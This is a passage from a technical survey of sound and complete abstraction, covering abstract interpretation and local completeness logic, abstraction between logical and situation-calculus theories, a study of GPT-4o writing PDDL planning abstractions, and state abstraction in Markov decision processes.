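The analyser's result then covers every state that the program can actually reach, so it misses no real error. The abstract version is *complete* if the two sides are equal. Completeness is therefore the commuting condition applied to sets of states, and soundness is one half of it. (Some researchers on causal models treat abstract interpretation as a special case of causal abstraction.)

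Among all the sound versions, there is a most precise one. Cousot (1996) attributes its existence to the Galois connection. The *best correct approximation* is $f^A = \alpha \circ f \circ \gamma$. To compute it, take every state that the description allows, run the program on all of them, and describe the results. An abstract version is sound exactly when it is no more precise than $f^A$. If $f^A$ is not complete, nothing else in the domain can be, so whether completeness is achievable depends only on the program and the domain. The test is whether

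$$A(f(S)) = A(f(A(S))).$$

In words, filling out the inputs to everything their description allows must not change the description of the outputs.

Bruni, Giacobazzi and colleagues (2023), in *A Correctness and Incorrectness Program Logic*, illustrate failure with a program that computes an absolute value:

```
if x < 0 then x := -x else skip
```

The command `skip` does nothing. Suppose that $x$ starts as −7 or 7. The program always ends with 7, which the interval $[7, 7]$ describes exactly. An interval analysis goes as follows:

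1. It describes the inputs as $[-7, 7]$.
2. The first branch keeps the negative part, $[-7, -1]$, and changing the sign gives $[1, 7]$.
3. The second branch keeps $[0, 7]$.
4. The smallest interval that contains both results is $[0, 7]$.

If the specification is "x is positive", the analyser reports a possible violation because 0 lies in $[0, 7]$, but this is a *false alarm*. The 0 comes from the first step, where the interval included every value between −7 and 7. No sound interval analysis that starts from $[-7, 7]$ could avoid the false alarm, because it must allow for an input of 0. Including the values in between is harmless when the inputs all have the same sign. From −7 and −5, for instance, the analysis gives $[5, 7]$, which is exact.

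A sound analysis is useful even if it is not complete. When the parcel record contained only the dock reading $d$, no abstract step for "careful" satisfied the commuting condition. Starting from $d = 0$, an analyser can still return the set $\{0, 1\}$, meaning that the parcel may or may not have arrived. This result is sound but not complete, because if the parcel starts on the shelf, one use of "careful" takes it only as far as the robot. If the specification is that the parcel must not yet be at the dock, the analyser raises a false alarm in that case.

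### Which specifications the guarantees cover

A specification is a set $Q$ of acceptable final states. It is *expressible* in a domain if $A(Q) = Q$. With intervals, "x is positive" is expressible as $[1, +\infty]$, but "x is not zero" is not expressible, because the smallest interval containing all non-zero integers also contains zero. In a domain built from cells, $Q$ is expressible exactly when it is a union of cells, that is, when the query "Is the state in $Q$?" has the same answer for all states within each cell.

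Giacobazzi, Logozzo and Ranzato, in *Analyzing Program Analyses* (2015), proved that if the analysis of a program is complete and $Q$ is expressible, then

$$f(S) \subseteq Q \quad \text{if and only if} \quad f^\sharp(\alpha(S)) \le \alpha(Q).$$

The analyser is then faithful to every query of the form "Does the program always finish in $Q$?" for expressible $Q$. Soundness alone guarantees only that an approved program is correct; a rejected program may also be correct.

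Both guarantees fail if $Q$ is not expressible. For example, let $Q$ be "x is not zero" and let the program be `skip`, whose analysis is complete in every domain.

- If $x$ starts at 0, the program violates $Q$. But the description of $Q$ is the interval of all integers, and $[0, 0]$ lies inside it, so an analyser that compares descriptions approves the program and misses an error.
- An analyser can avoid this by comparing its result with $Q$ itself. If $x$ starts as −1 or 1, the program satisfies $Q$, but the result $[-1, 1]$ contains 0 and the analyser raises a false alarm.

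The vase raises the same problem. With both tag readers, the commuting condition holds for all three actions, so the analysis of any plan is complete. Let $Q$ be "the vase is intact", and suppose the parcel starts on the shelf with the vase intact. Every reading is compatible with an intact vase, so $A(Q)$ is the set of all six states. An analyser that compares descriptions therefore approves "fast", although that action breaks the vase. An analyser that compares with $Q$ itself raises an alarm both after "fast" and after two uses of "careful", because both plans end with the reading (0, 1). A proof of completeness covers only the properties that readings can express, so it is not evidence that the readings include everything important.

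An incomplete analysis can still raise a correct alarm. Giacobazzi and colleagues describe a loop that starts with $x = 9$ and $y = 0$, and subtracts 1 from $x$ and adds 1 to $y$ until $x$ is 0. It ends with $y = 9$, which violates the specification $y < 9$. Interval analysis can establish only that $y$ is at least 0. Octagon analysis, which also records limits on the sum and difference of two variables, establishes that $y$ is exactly 9. Both analyses raise a correct alarm, but only the octagon analysis is complete for this program, so only its alarm lets a user conclude that the error is real. Giacobazzi and colleagues suggest using completeness proofs to rank alarms, with those from analyses without such a proof ranked lower.

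### Why completeness is rare

Two domains are complete for every program, but neither is useful. One describes every set exactly, so it abstracts nothing, and the other has only one description, "anything". The main theorem of *Analyzing Program Analyses* is that these are the only two among domains whose descriptions a computer can work with. Every other domain of this kind has a program on which every sound analysis using it raises a false alarm.

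Carpenter and Giacobazzi (2026), in *Elusive but Coverable*, use a very simple program to prove a version of the theorem for a single set of inputs:

1. The domain loses some information, so there is a set $S$ that is smaller than $A(S)$. Pick a state $a$ that is in $A(S)$ but not in $S$.
2. The domain can express something other than "anything", so some description excludes some state $b$.
3. Let the program return $b$ if its input is $a$, and run forever on any other input.

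The program never returns on inputs in $S$. On inputs in $A(S)$ it can return $b$, and the domain distinguishes $\{b\}$ from the empty set because at least one description excludes $b$. So the two sides of the completeness equation differ. With intervals, we can take $S = \{0, 10\}$, $a = 7$ and $b = 100$. The analyser warns that the program might return 100, although it never returns on inputs 0 and 10.

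The theorem applies to the best correct approximation itself, however much computation that would take, so false alarms can't be blamed only on a practical analyser's need to stop and give an answer. Bruni, Giacobazzi and colleagues make this point explicitly in *Local Completeness in Abstract Interpretation*. Undecidability causes a further difficulty. Giacobazzi and colleagues proved that, for any non-trivial domain of the usual kind, no algorithm can list exactly the programs for which the domain is complete, and no algorithm can list exactly those for which it is incomplete.

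Analysers also lose precision because they work through a program piece by piece. Bruni and colleagues (2023) give an example with two commands. The first leaves an even $x$ alone and adds 1 to an odd $x$. The second sets $x$ to 0 if it is even and to 1 if it is odd. Starting from 0 or 1, the first command produces 0 or 2, and the second then always produces 0. An interval analyser describes the intermediate result as $[0, 2]$, which also contains 1, so its final result is $[0, 1]$. The analyser used the best correct approximation of each command, but the best correct approximation of the whole program would give $[0, 0]$. Complete steps do not lose precision in this way, because a sequence of complete steps is itself complete.

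The result therefore depends on how the program is written. Let $y$ be 2 and $z$ be 3, and suppose a sign analysis records only that both are positive. It finds that $y \times z$ is positive. The expression $y \times (z - 1) + y$ has the same value, but from the recorded signs, $z - 1$ could be zero or positive. The sign domain in this example has no description for "zero or positive", so the analysis cannot determine the sign of the sum. As the 2023 paper reports, Bruni and other researchers proved in 2020 that no non-trivial analysis can treat all equivalent programs alike.

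A small change to a program can make its analysis less precise. Giacobazzi and colleagues consider a loop that starts with $x = 9$ and subtracts 1 as long as $x$ is positive. Interval analysis correctly gives $x = 0$ at the end. If the loop subtracts 2 instead, $x$ takes the values 9, 7, 5, 3, 1 and −1. The analysis approximates these values by the interval $[-1, 9]$, and applying the exit condition $x \le 0$ leaves $[-1, 0]$, although the only possible final value is −1. A division by $x$ on the next line would cause a false alarm. Every assignment in this program is complete for intervals, and intervals can express the loop's condition exactly. The analysis is still imprecise because the interval includes 0, which lies between the reachable values −1 and 1 and satisfies the exit condition. Bruni and colleagues prove that no such condition is complete for intervals over all inputs.

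Analysers can still be useful. The overview page *Abstract Interpretation* notes that industry uses analysers that raise few or no false alarms, but for specific families of programs and properties.

### Refining the domain

A natural response to a false alarm is to add the missing description to the domain. The *complete shell* of a domain is the least detailed refinement that makes it complete for a given program or set of commands, and it exists for all computable programs. A domain is complete exactly when it can express, for each of its descriptions $a$, the largest set of inputs from which the program always ends within $\gamma(a)$, so the shell must be able to express all of these sets.

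For the absolute-value program, the largest set of inputs that guarantees the result "x is positive" is "x is not zero", so the shell must include a description of that set. For the result $[5, 9]$, the set is $[-9, -5]$ together with $[5, 9]$. Continuing like this gives a domain of intervals with an optional hole centred on zero. This modest extension works only if the analyser treats the program as a single step.

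An analyser that works through the code also needs the tests $x < 0$ and $x \ge 0$ to be complete, which is far more demanding. For the test $x \ge 0$ to guarantee a result in $[5, 9]$, the input must either lie in $[5, 9]$ or be negative, since the test discards negative numbers. For $x < 0$ to guarantee a result in $[-4, -2]$, the input must either lie in $[-4, -2]$ or be non-negative. A domain that can express both of these conditions can also express their intersection, $[-4, -2] \cup [5, 9]$. By the same reasoning, it must express the union of any negative interval and any non-negative interval. Tests against other numbers require sets with gaps elsewhere, and the domain soon approaches the set of all sets of integers. Bruni and colleagues judge that the complete shell for these two tests alone is already nearly the concrete domain and is useless for practical verification.

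In the parcel task the shell remains small. The domain initially expresses only the dock reading. The parcel is guaranteed to be at the dock after one use of "careful" only if it is on the robot or already at the dock, so the domain has to express that set. Combining this set with "not at the dock" gives "on the robot". The shell therefore recovers all three positions, which is the information that the shelf reader supplied. Refinement then stops without adding the vase's condition, because no action moves the parcel differently when the vase is broken. Refinement for completeness adds what the domain needs to predict the properties it can already express, so it would track the vase's condition only if someone first made that condition one of those properties.

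Adding arbitrary detail doesn't reliably make a domain complete. Giacobazzi and colleagues note that a coarse domain may be complete for a program when a more precise one is not, as with the two maps of the hallway.

### Completeness on chosen inputs

Someone who calls the absolute-value program only with negative numbers does not need the analysis to be complete for $\{-7, 7\}$. This is the idea behind *local completeness*, which Bruni, Giacobazzi and colleagues, in *A Logic for Locally Complete Abstract Interpretations*, introduced in 2021. It requires the completeness equation only for a particular set of inputs $p$:

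$$A(f(p)) = A(f(A(p))).$$

Their later survey applies this to the absolute-value program with all odd integers as inputs. The true results are the odd positive integers, whose description is $[1, +\infty]$. The analysis describes the inputs by the interval of all integers, so it gives $[0, +\infty]$ and would falsely warn of a division by zero. With only the negative odd integers as inputs, the analysis gives $[1, +\infty]$, which matches the description of the true results, so it is locally complete.

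If the equation holds for $p$, it also holds for every set between $p$ and $A(p)$. In the parcel task with only the dock reader, "careful" is locally complete on the set of two states in which the vase is intact and the parcel is on the shelf or the robot, because "careful" can lead to either reading from that set. It remains locally complete if we add either of the corresponding states with a broken vase. So an analyst can check a few well-chosen states instead of a large set with the same description. *Model Checking as Program Verification by Abstract Interpretation (Extended Version)* (2025) uses this shortcut to reduce false alarms in model checking, a method of verifying that a system's possible behaviours satisfy a logical formula.

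The 2021 paper also introduced a proof system, *local completeness logic*. Its statements are triples $[p]\;c\;[q]$, where $c$ is a program, $p$ is a set of inputs and $q$ is a set of outputs. If the logic proves such a triple, three things hold:

- every state in $q$ is one that $c$ can really reach from $p$;
- the analysis of $c$ is locally complete on $p$;
- $q$ has the same description as the full set of reachable results, $c(p)$.

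These imply that, for any expressible specification $Q$, the program is correct on $p$ if and only if $q \subseteq Q$. If all reachable results are acceptable, so are those in $q$. Conversely, if $q \subseteq Q$, then $c(p) \subseteq A(c(p)) = A(q) \subseteq A(Q) = Q$. A small sample of real results is therefore enough to determine whether the program is correct, provided that the sample has the same description as the full set.

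The survey gives these examples for the absolute-value program and intervals:

| Inputs $p$ | Results $q$ | Can the logic prove the triple? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −7, −5, −3, −1 | 1, 7 | Yes, and it follows that the result is always positive |
| −1, 0, 7 | 0, 7 | Yes, and 0 is a real violation of "x is positive" |
| −3, −1, 5, 7 | 1, 7 | No, because the interval $[-3, 7]$ introduces an input of 0 |

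In the last case, 1 and 7 are real results with the right description, but local completeness fails.

A larger example is a loop that may repeatedly subtract 1 from $x$ while $x$ is above 0, or add 1 while $x$ is below 1000. Starting from 1 or 999, $x$ can reach all 1,001 integers from 0 to 1000. The logic proves a triple whose only results are 0, 2 and 1000. These three values are enough to show that $x$ never exceeds 1000, and 0 and 2 are counterexamples to the claim that $x$ is always at least 100.

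Two older logics each provide half of this. In Hoare logic, which dates from the 1960s, a triple $\{p\}\;c\;\{q\}$ means that $q$ contains every reachable result. If $q$ meets the specification, the program is correct, but an unacceptable state in $q$ may be one that the program never reaches. Peter O'Hearn's incorrectness logic of 2020 reverses the inclusion, so that $q$ contains only reachable results. Any unacceptable state in $q$ is then a real error, but finding none does not show that the program is correct, since the logic allows users to discard results from $q$ until none remain. Local completeness logic allows them to discard results only if the description stays the same. In the one-description domain, everything has the same description, so this restriction has no effect, and Bruni and colleagues show that the logic then coincides with incorrectness logic. The guarantee of correctness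 also becomes trivial, because the only specification that this domain can express accepts every result.

A proof must establish local completeness for each basic command on the states that reach it. If this fails, one option is to add a single description to the domain that fixes the failed step, then try again. This process may never finish, as with counterexample-guided refinement, which uses false alarms to decide what detail to add. No logic of this kind can prove all the triples that satisfy the three conditions, unless the domain's only description is "anything".

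Carpenter and Giacobazzi show that restricting attention to one set of inputs does not restore decidability. If the set is non-empty and the domain cannot express it exactly, no algorithm can list all the programs that are locally complete on it, or all those that are not. For domains such as intervals, they also give a procedure that transforms any program into a locally complete one. The new program runs forever whenever the original would have returned a result outside $A(f(p))$ on an input in $A(p)$. For the absolute-value program with inputs −7 and 7, the new version still returns 7 on both, but it runs forever on every integer from −6 to 6, so it no longer computes their absolute values. The equation now holds because the procedure has changed the concrete system to suit the abstract one.

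### Best possible and nearly complete analyses

More recent work uses a weaker criterion than completeness. Giacobazzi and Ranzato (2025), in *The Best of Abstract Interpretations*, present a logic for proving that a step-by-step analysis has produced the best result available in its domain, which means that none of the imprecision comes from composing the steps. *The Program Logic of Abstract Interpretation* (2026) certifies this differently, using triples that track a concrete set alongside its description. An engineer can use such a certificate to decide whether to improve the analyser or the domain. The certificate does not rule out false alarms, since $[0, 7]$ was already the best result in the domain for the absolute-value program from $[-7, 7]$.

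*Partial completeness* instead allows the two sides of the completeness equation to differ by up to a chosen amount $\varepsilon$. One way to measure the difference is to count the extra values in the analyser's result. For inputs −7 and 7, the exact description is $[7, 7]$ and the analysis gives $[0, 7]$, which has seven extra values. For inputs $-n$ and $n$ there are $n$ extra values, so no finite $\varepsilon$ bounds the difference for all inputs, though one can for all inputs up to a given size.

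Such bounds follow from Campion and colleagues' *abstract Lipschitz continuity*, which requires that, for some constant $k$, the distance between the descriptions of two outputs be at most $k$ times the distance between the descriptions of the corresponding inputs. Under mild assumptions about the distance, this implies full completeness, because a set $S$ and its round trip $A(S)$ have the same description. The distance between their descriptions is therefore 0, so the distance between the descriptions of their outputs must also be 0. The bound is more informative when engineers have proved the condition for one description of the inputs but the analyser uses another. The analyser's error is then at most $k$ times the largest distance, measured with the first description, between an input and the analyser's approximation of it.

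These results measure the imprecision but do not overturn the 2015 theorem, and an error that is small by this measure can still matter a great deal. When the inputs to the absolute-value program are all the odd integers, the analysis gives $[0, +\infty]$ where the exact description is $[1, +\infty]$. The only extra value is zero, which causes the false warning about division.

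## Sound and complete abstraction between logical theories

Planners and theorem provers often start from a *theory* instead of a program's text. A theory is a list of statements, its *axioms*, with rules for deriving further statements, its *theorems*. It may leave some facts undetermined, such as whether the vase was already broken when the robot arrived. Here an abstraction replaces a detailed theory with a simpler one, and the queries are about what follows from the theory, such as whether a statement is a theorem or whether a plan will reach the goal.

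### More theorems, fewer theorems or the same ones

Giunchiglia and Walsh represent an abstraction by a function $f$ that translates every formula of the concrete theory into a formula of the abstract one. They classify abstractions by their effect on what is provable:

- *theorem-increasing* (TI): if $\varphi$ is a theorem of the concrete theory, $f(\varphi)$ is a theorem of the abstract theory;
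- *theorem-decreasing* (TD): if $f(\varphi)$ is a theorem of the abstract theory, $\varphi$ is a theorem of the concrete theory;
- *theorem-constant* (TC): both of these hold.

ABSTRIPS, a planning program from the 1970s, used a TI abstraction. It ranked each action's preconditions by importance and planned first with only the most important ones. For example, the rule for climbing an object might omit the condition that the object is climbable. Any plan that satisfies all the preconditions also satisfies the ones that are kept, so no plan is lost, but it also becomes possible to prove in the abstract theory that the robot can climb things that it can't.

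One TD abstraction is a program that replaces each quantified formula with a single letter and then uses only propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". Whatever it proves is a theorem of the original theory. But it can't prove the theorem "for every $x$, either $p(x)$ or not $p(x)$", because that formula becomes a single letter $r$. Giving each predicate its own new name is a TC abstraction.

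A TI abstraction gives reliable negative answers. If $f(\varphi)$ has no proof, neither does $\varphi$, and a theorem prover can stop looking for one. A TD abstraction gives reliable positive answers. TC abstractions give both, but they seldom simplify much. A TC abstraction can't turn an undecidable theory into a decidable one, because a program that could decide which abstract formulas are theorems could also decide whether $\varphi$ is a theorem by computing $f(\varphi)$ and checking the result.

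Most of the abstractions that Giunchiglia and Walsh reviewed are TI. People used the abstract proof as an outline and tried to fill in the missing steps, so they wanted every concrete theorem to have an outline. The drawback is that some outlines can't be filled in.

### False proofs and contradictions

*Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2024) repeats a standard example of an abstraction that leads to an unsupported conclusion. A concrete theory contains the axioms "Japanese cars are reliable" and "European cars are fast". If an abstraction renames both kinds of car "foreign car", the abstract theory contains "foreign cars are reliable", which implies that a European car is reliable, although the concrete theory doesn't imply this. David Plaisted, who proposed an early general theory of abstraction for theorem proving, called this the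 *false proof* problem.

Sometimes the abstract theory is inconsistent. Suppose pressing a switch turns a lamp on if it was off, and off if it was on. If an abstraction drops the conditions about the lamp's earlier state, the abstract theory implies that pressing the switch leaves the lamp both on and off. In classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction, so every abstract formula becomes a theorem and the theory no longer rules anything out.

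Giunchiglia and Walsh (1993), in *The Inevitability of Inconsistent Abstract Spaces*, showed that this can't be prevented in advance for TI abstractions that are not TC. Their conditions are weak: the logic treats negation in the usual way, for instance, and the translation has to work for whatever axioms the user supplies. If the translation also preserves negation, so that $f(\text{not } \varphi)$ is "not $f(\varphi)$", a short argument shows why:

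1. The abstraction is not TC, so there is a formula $\varphi$ that the concrete theory does not prove although the abstract theory proves $f(\varphi)$.
2. Add "not $\varphi$" to the concrete axioms. The concrete theory remains consistent, because otherwise it would already have proved $\varphi$.
3. The abstract theory gains the axiom "not $f(\varphi)$" and still proves $f(\varphi)$, so it is inconsistent.

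For example, a translation that deletes the arguments of predicates turns both $P(a)$ and $P(b)$ into $P$. A theory with the single axiom $P(a)$ does not prove $P(b)$, but its abstraction proves $P$. Adding "not $P(b)$" leaves the concrete theory consistent, but the abstract theory then contains both "$P$" and "not $P$".

Researchers disagreed about how much a contradiction in the abstract theory matters. Nils Nilsson gave an example in which blocks A and C are each on the other, and wrote that such a contradiction "causes no problems". Josh Tenenberg objected that the contradiction removes all constraints on which actions to choose next. Nilsson has a point if the planner does little reasoning in the abstract theory, because many proofs never use the contradiction. But a proof that uses it will never lead to a concrete proof, and an unrestricted search can waste a lot of time on such proofs.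 Giunchiglia and Walsh think a contradiction always means something has gone wrong, and that users should decide case by case whether to worry about it.

TD abstractions always preserve consistency, because if the abstract theory proved everything, the concrete one would too. Tenenberg therefore proposed keeping only some of the axioms when merging predicates. Under a slightly strengthened version of this rule, an abstract axiom is kept only if every concrete formula that translates to it is a theorem. "Foreign cars are reliable" would be kept only if the concrete theory also proved that European cars are reliable. The drawbacks are that some concrete theorems lose their abstract counterparts, and that no algorithm can decide in general which axioms to keep.

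### Abstracting the models first

Nayak and Levy (1995), in *A Semantic Theory of Abstractions*, objected that a translation of formulas does not express the assumptions that justify an abstraction. They proposed starting with *models*. A model of a theory is a possible state of affairs in which all its axioms are true, and it specifies which objects exist and which predicates hold of them. To build an abstraction, the designer first defines every abstract predicate in the concrete language, which determines an abstract model for each concrete one. The designer then writes axioms that describe the abstract models.

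In the car example, "$x$ is a foreign car" would mean "$x$ is a Japanese car or $x$ is a European car". Some concrete models contain an unreliable European car, so "foreign cars are reliable" is false in some of the abstract models and can't be an axiom. "Every foreign car is reliable or fast" is true in all the abstract models, so it can be an axiom.

Nayak and Levy call an abstraction *model-increasing* if the abstract model obtained from any model of the concrete theory satisfies the abstract axioms. This rules out false proofs, since a theorem of the abstract theory is true in all these abstract models, so its translation into concrete terms is true in every concrete model. It also rules out new contradictions, because a consistent concrete theory has a model, and the abstract model obtained from it shows that the abstract theory is consistent. A theory with no axioms would meet the condition,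 so they also define the *strongest* model-increasing abstraction, which exactly captures the intended abstraction of the models.

### Theories about actions

Nayak and Levy discuss theories that describe a fixed state of affairs, but planning also requires a description of what actions do. Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance use the *situation calculus*, a logical language in which a *situation* is a history of actions starting from an initial situation. Facts that actions can change are called *fluents*. A theory in this language specifies what is true initially, when each action is possible and how each action affects the fluents.

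The high-level (abstract) theory and the low-level (concrete) theory each have their own actions and fluents. A *refinement mapping* $m$ connects them. It assigns to every high-level action a low-level program that carries it out, and to every high-level fluent a low-level formula that says when it holds. The program may leave choices open. For the parcel task, a designer might choose this mapping:

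- "AtShelf" means that the parcel is on the shelf, and "Delivered" means that it is at the dock;
- "deliver" means: check that the parcel is on the shelf, then either use "fast" once or use "careful" twice.

A *bisimulation* relates situations in a high-level model to situations in a low-level model. For every related pair, three things must be true:

1. The two situations agree on every high-level fluent, as translated by $m$.
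2. If a high-level action is possible, its program can run in the low-level situation, with some result that is related to the result of the high-level action.
3. If the program for a high-level action can run to completion, the high-level action is possible, and the two results are related.

Two models are *bisimilar* if some bisimulation relates their initial situations. The high-level theory is a *sound* abstraction if every model of the low-level theory is bisimilar to some model of the high-level theory. It is *complete* if every model of the high-level theory is bisimilar to some model of the low-level theory.

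Suppose the low-level theory specifies that the parcel starts on the shelf but not whether the vase is broken. It then has two models, one with the vase intact and one with it broken. In the high-level theory, the parcel is initially on the shelf and not delivered. The action "deliver" moves the parcel to the dock and is possible exactly when the parcel is on the shelf. This theory has only one model, which is bisimilar to both low-level models, so the abstraction is sound and complete.

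If the high-level language also includes the fluent "VaseIntact", no high-level theory with this mapping is sound. When the vase starts intact, "deliver" can leave it intact or broken, depending on which option the program takes, but a high-level action has only one result. Banihashemi and colleagues prove more generally that, in a sound abstraction, all the ways of carrying out a high-level action have the same effects on the high-level fluents. The designer can meet this condition by splitting the action into "deliver carefully" and "deliver fast", or by removing "VaseIntact" from the language, but the theory doesn't determine which to choose.

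### What a planner can conclude

If the abstraction is sound and the high-level theory proves that a sequence of actions is possible and reaches a goal, then the low-level theory proves that some way of carrying out the sequence reaches the goal. A planner can also choose how to carry out each action separately, without having to change an earlier choice. With five actions and ten candidate programs for each, that means at most 50 attempts instead of up to 100,000 combinations. But if the low-level theory leaves facts open, the right choice may depend on them, so a planner is certain to obtain a single definite low-level plan only when the low-level information is complete.

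As in program analysis, the guarantee covers only what the abstract system can express, so a planner without "VaseIntact" may carry out "deliver" with "fast". Banihashemi and colleagues also use the mapping in reverse, to describe a low-level agent's actions to a client or manager in high-level terms. These reports have the same limit, so a manager would read "deliver" whether or not the vase had survived.

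With a sound abstraction, the planner can still miss plans that work. If the high-level theory omitted the parcel's starting location, the abstraction would still be sound, but the theory could no longer prove that "deliver" is possible. An abstraction is complete if, whenever the low-level theory proves that some way of carrying out a high-level sequence reaches a goal, the high-level theory proves that the sequence reaches it. If the abstraction is complete but not sound, the planner has to check each plan at the low level.

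Sound abstractions thus behave like TD abstractions, and complete ones like TI abstractions. "Sound" has a related meaning in program analysis, where the abstract system also allows for everything the concrete one might do.

Banihashemi and colleagues' main example is a shipment that has to go from a warehouse to a café. Route A leads to an intermediate stop, and routes B and C lead from there to the café. Priority shipments may not use route B. The high-level theory doesn't determine whether this shipment has priority. In the low-level theory, a shipment has priority if and only if it is express or the weather is bad. This shipment is express, so it has priority.

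The high-level theory entails that taking route A, then route C, and delivering the shipment will work. Because the abstraction is sound, there is a way to carry out this plan at the low level. In this case, it consists of driving along four roads, unloading the shipment and getting a signature. However, the abstraction is not complete, because the high-level theory also has a model in which the shipment has no priority and can take route B, and no low-level model matches it. This model resembles a meaningless state in a database. Adding a full list of the routes and the fact that the shipment has priority to the high-level theory makes the abstraction complete as well as sound.

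Proving three things in the low-level theory is enough to verify soundness: the translated initial facts are true; after any sequence of high-level actions, the translated preconditions of each action hold exactly when its program can run; and the translated effects are correct. Hofmann (2023), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots*, extends the approach to noisy sensors and actions, using a bisimulation between a non-stochastic high-level program and a stochastic low-level one.

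### Complete but not sound

Banihashemi and colleagues also give an example of the opposite failure. Their example uses only letters, but it can be read as describing a printer. The two actions are pressing the switch and printing, and both theories use the same names for everything.

| | Low-level theory | High-level theory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plugged in at the start? | Not stated | No |
| On at the start? | No | No |
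| Effect of pressing the switch | Turns the printer on if it is plugged in | Never turns the printer on |
| When is printing possible? | When the printer is on | Never |

The high-level theory has one model, in which the printer is unplugged. The abstraction is complete because the low-level theory has a matching model, in which the printer is unplugged, so pressing the switch does nothing and printing is never possible. The abstraction is not sound, because the low-level theory also has a model in which the printer is plugged in, and no high-level model matches that one.

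A planner using the high-level theory would conclude that printing is impossible, although pressing the switch and then printing works if the printer is plugged in. This doesn't violate the completeness guarantee, because the low-level theory doesn't specify whether the printer is plugged in. It therefore doesn't prove that the plan works, so the high-level theory doesn't have to prove it either.

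Soundness implies completeness if the high-level theory settles every question about the initial situation that its language can express, and the low-level theory has at least one model. Such a high-level theory has essentially only one model, because its axioms determine the effects of every action. Soundness guarantees that some low-level model matches this one, so every high-level model has a match. The shipment theory fails the first condition because it leaves the shipment's priority open. Completeness doesn't imply soundness even when the high-level theory settles everything about the initial situation. The printer example has such a theory, and its abstraction is complete but not sound.

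### Abstractions written by a language model

These definitions give criteria for a good abstraction, but someone still has to write one. In *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains*, Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance (2025) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4o could do this. Newer models have since surpassed GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, so its scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

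Each of the 35 test cases contained a planning domain and problem in PDDL, a standard language for planning tasks, with a short description and the purpose of the abstraction in plain English. The model had to write an abstract domain and problem to suit that purpose. Some prompts included a full worked example (one-shot) and others did not (zero-shot). The researchers ran each case five times and checked the results with VAL, which detects syntax errors, and the planner Fast Downward. Human experts then scored how much of the necessary change was made correctly and how much of what should have stayed the same did. The table gives simple averages of the scores for the individual cases.

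| Type of abstraction | Example | Cases | Needed changes made | Other parts preserved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drop a parameter (zero-shot) | Leave out a hotel room's view | 10 | over 99% | over 99% |
| Merge alternative actions (one-shot) | "Book hotel" and "book Airbnb" become "book accommodation" | 8 | 97% | 96% |
| Merge alternative actions (zero-shot) | As above | 8 | 91% | 95% |
| Merge a sequence of actions (one-shot) | Entering a username and a password becomes "log in" | 11 | 80% | 91% |
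| Merge alternative sequences (one-shot) | Ways to hold a workshop on campus or online become one action | 6 | 61% | 97% |

The model usually merged actions correctly, and most of its errors were in the predicates. It often failed to combine several low-level predicates into one. In the hardest category, it also tended to use "or" in preconditions, which the prompt had forbidden, instead of defining a new predicate to cover both options.

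The model lost some points because the purpose was unclear. In one example, a delivery robot goes to a restaurant, collects an order, takes it to the client's home and hands it over. The experts expected two abstract actions, "pick up" and "deliver", but the model sometimes combined them into one. The researchers note that a more specific statement of purpose fixes this.

The study did not establish that any generated abstraction was sound. Soundness is relative to a refinement mapping, and the researchers did not ask the model for one. VAL and Fast Downward processed only the abstract files, so they could show that an abstract plan exists but not that anyone could carry it out in the concrete domain. The experts compared the output with a sample abstraction known to be sound, which is informative but does not prove that the output is sound.

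PDDL problems have finitely many objects and a fully specified initial state, so Banihashemi and colleagues expect model checking could verify soundness and completeness once someone supplies a mapping. Under the condition above, proving soundness would also prove completeness. They also propose writing the purpose of the abstraction as formal constraints on the mapping. Someone would still have to include everything important in that purpose. If the stated purpose were only to merge the ways of delivering a parcel, an abstraction without the vase could pass both checks.

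## State abstraction in sequential decision problems

In reinforcement learning, people use an abstract system to find a good policy for the concrete one. If the commuting condition holds and the reward is constant on cells, the abstract system gives the exact return of every policy that depends only on the abstract state. Under these two conditions, no policy that also uses the discarded detail can do better than the best of these. Some weaker conditions are also enough to find an optimal policy.

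### Homomorphisms and bisimulations

Ravindran and Barto, in *Approximate Homomorphisms*, use a version of Zeigler's homomorphism for Markov decision processes that maps actions as well as states. Besides the abstraction map $\alpha$, it has a function $g_c$ for each concrete state $c$, which sends each action available in $c$ to an abstract action. Let $T$ be the concrete transition probabilities and $R(c, a)$ the expected reward for taking action $a$ in state $c$, with $U$ and $\bar R$ as their abstract counterparts. The maps form a *reward-preserving homomorphism* if, for every $c$, $a$ and abstract state $x'$,

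$$U(x' \mid \alpha(c), g_c(a)) = \sum_{c' : \alpha(c') = x'} T(c' \mid c, a) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \bar R(\alpha(c), g_c(a)) = R(c, a).$$

The first equation is the commuting condition for processes that involve chance, and the second requires the rewards to match. Every abstract state and action must also have a concrete counterpart. The pair of tag readings (1, 1) has none, so a designer has to delete it before applying the test. The test therefore does not cover the reward of 1.5 that the proxy assigns to that pair.

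Mapping actions as well as states allows more merging. Ravindran and Barto's example is a grid symmetric about a diagonal, with the goal in one corner. Moving east from a square on one side is equivalent to moving north from its mirror image, so the two squares can share an abstract state in which both moves are the same abstract action. In the parcel task, "fast" and "wait" both do nothing while the parcel is on the robot, and at the dock all three actions do nothing. If we leave the vase out of the state and merge these actions, the eighteen combinations of state and action become six.

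A *stochastic bisimulation* keeps the action names and relates two states only if, for every action, they have the same expected reward and the same total probability of entering each cell of the partition. *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) gives an algorithm for finding the coarsest such partition. The algorithm starts with a rough partition, such as one that groups states with equal rewards, and repeatedly splits any cell whose members differ in their probability of entering some other cell, until no cell needs splitting.

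### Why values carry over

The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state. To use an abstract policy in the concrete task, one has to *lift* it. If the abstract policy chooses abstract action $b$ with probability $p$, the lifted policy divides $p$ equally among the concrete actions that $g_c$ maps to $b$. The lifted policy has the same value in $c$ as the abstract policy has in $\alpha(c)$. The proof is by induction on the number of steps, with $V_n$ and $\bar V_n$ as the concrete and abstract values when only the next $n$ rewards count:

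1. With no steps left, both values are 0.
2. Suppose that the values agree for $n$ steps, so that $V_n(c') = \bar V_n(\alpha(c'))$ for every $c'$. With $n + 1$ steps left, taking action $a$ in $c$ is worth $R(c, a) + \gamma \sum_{c'} T(c' \mid c, a)\, V_n(c')$.
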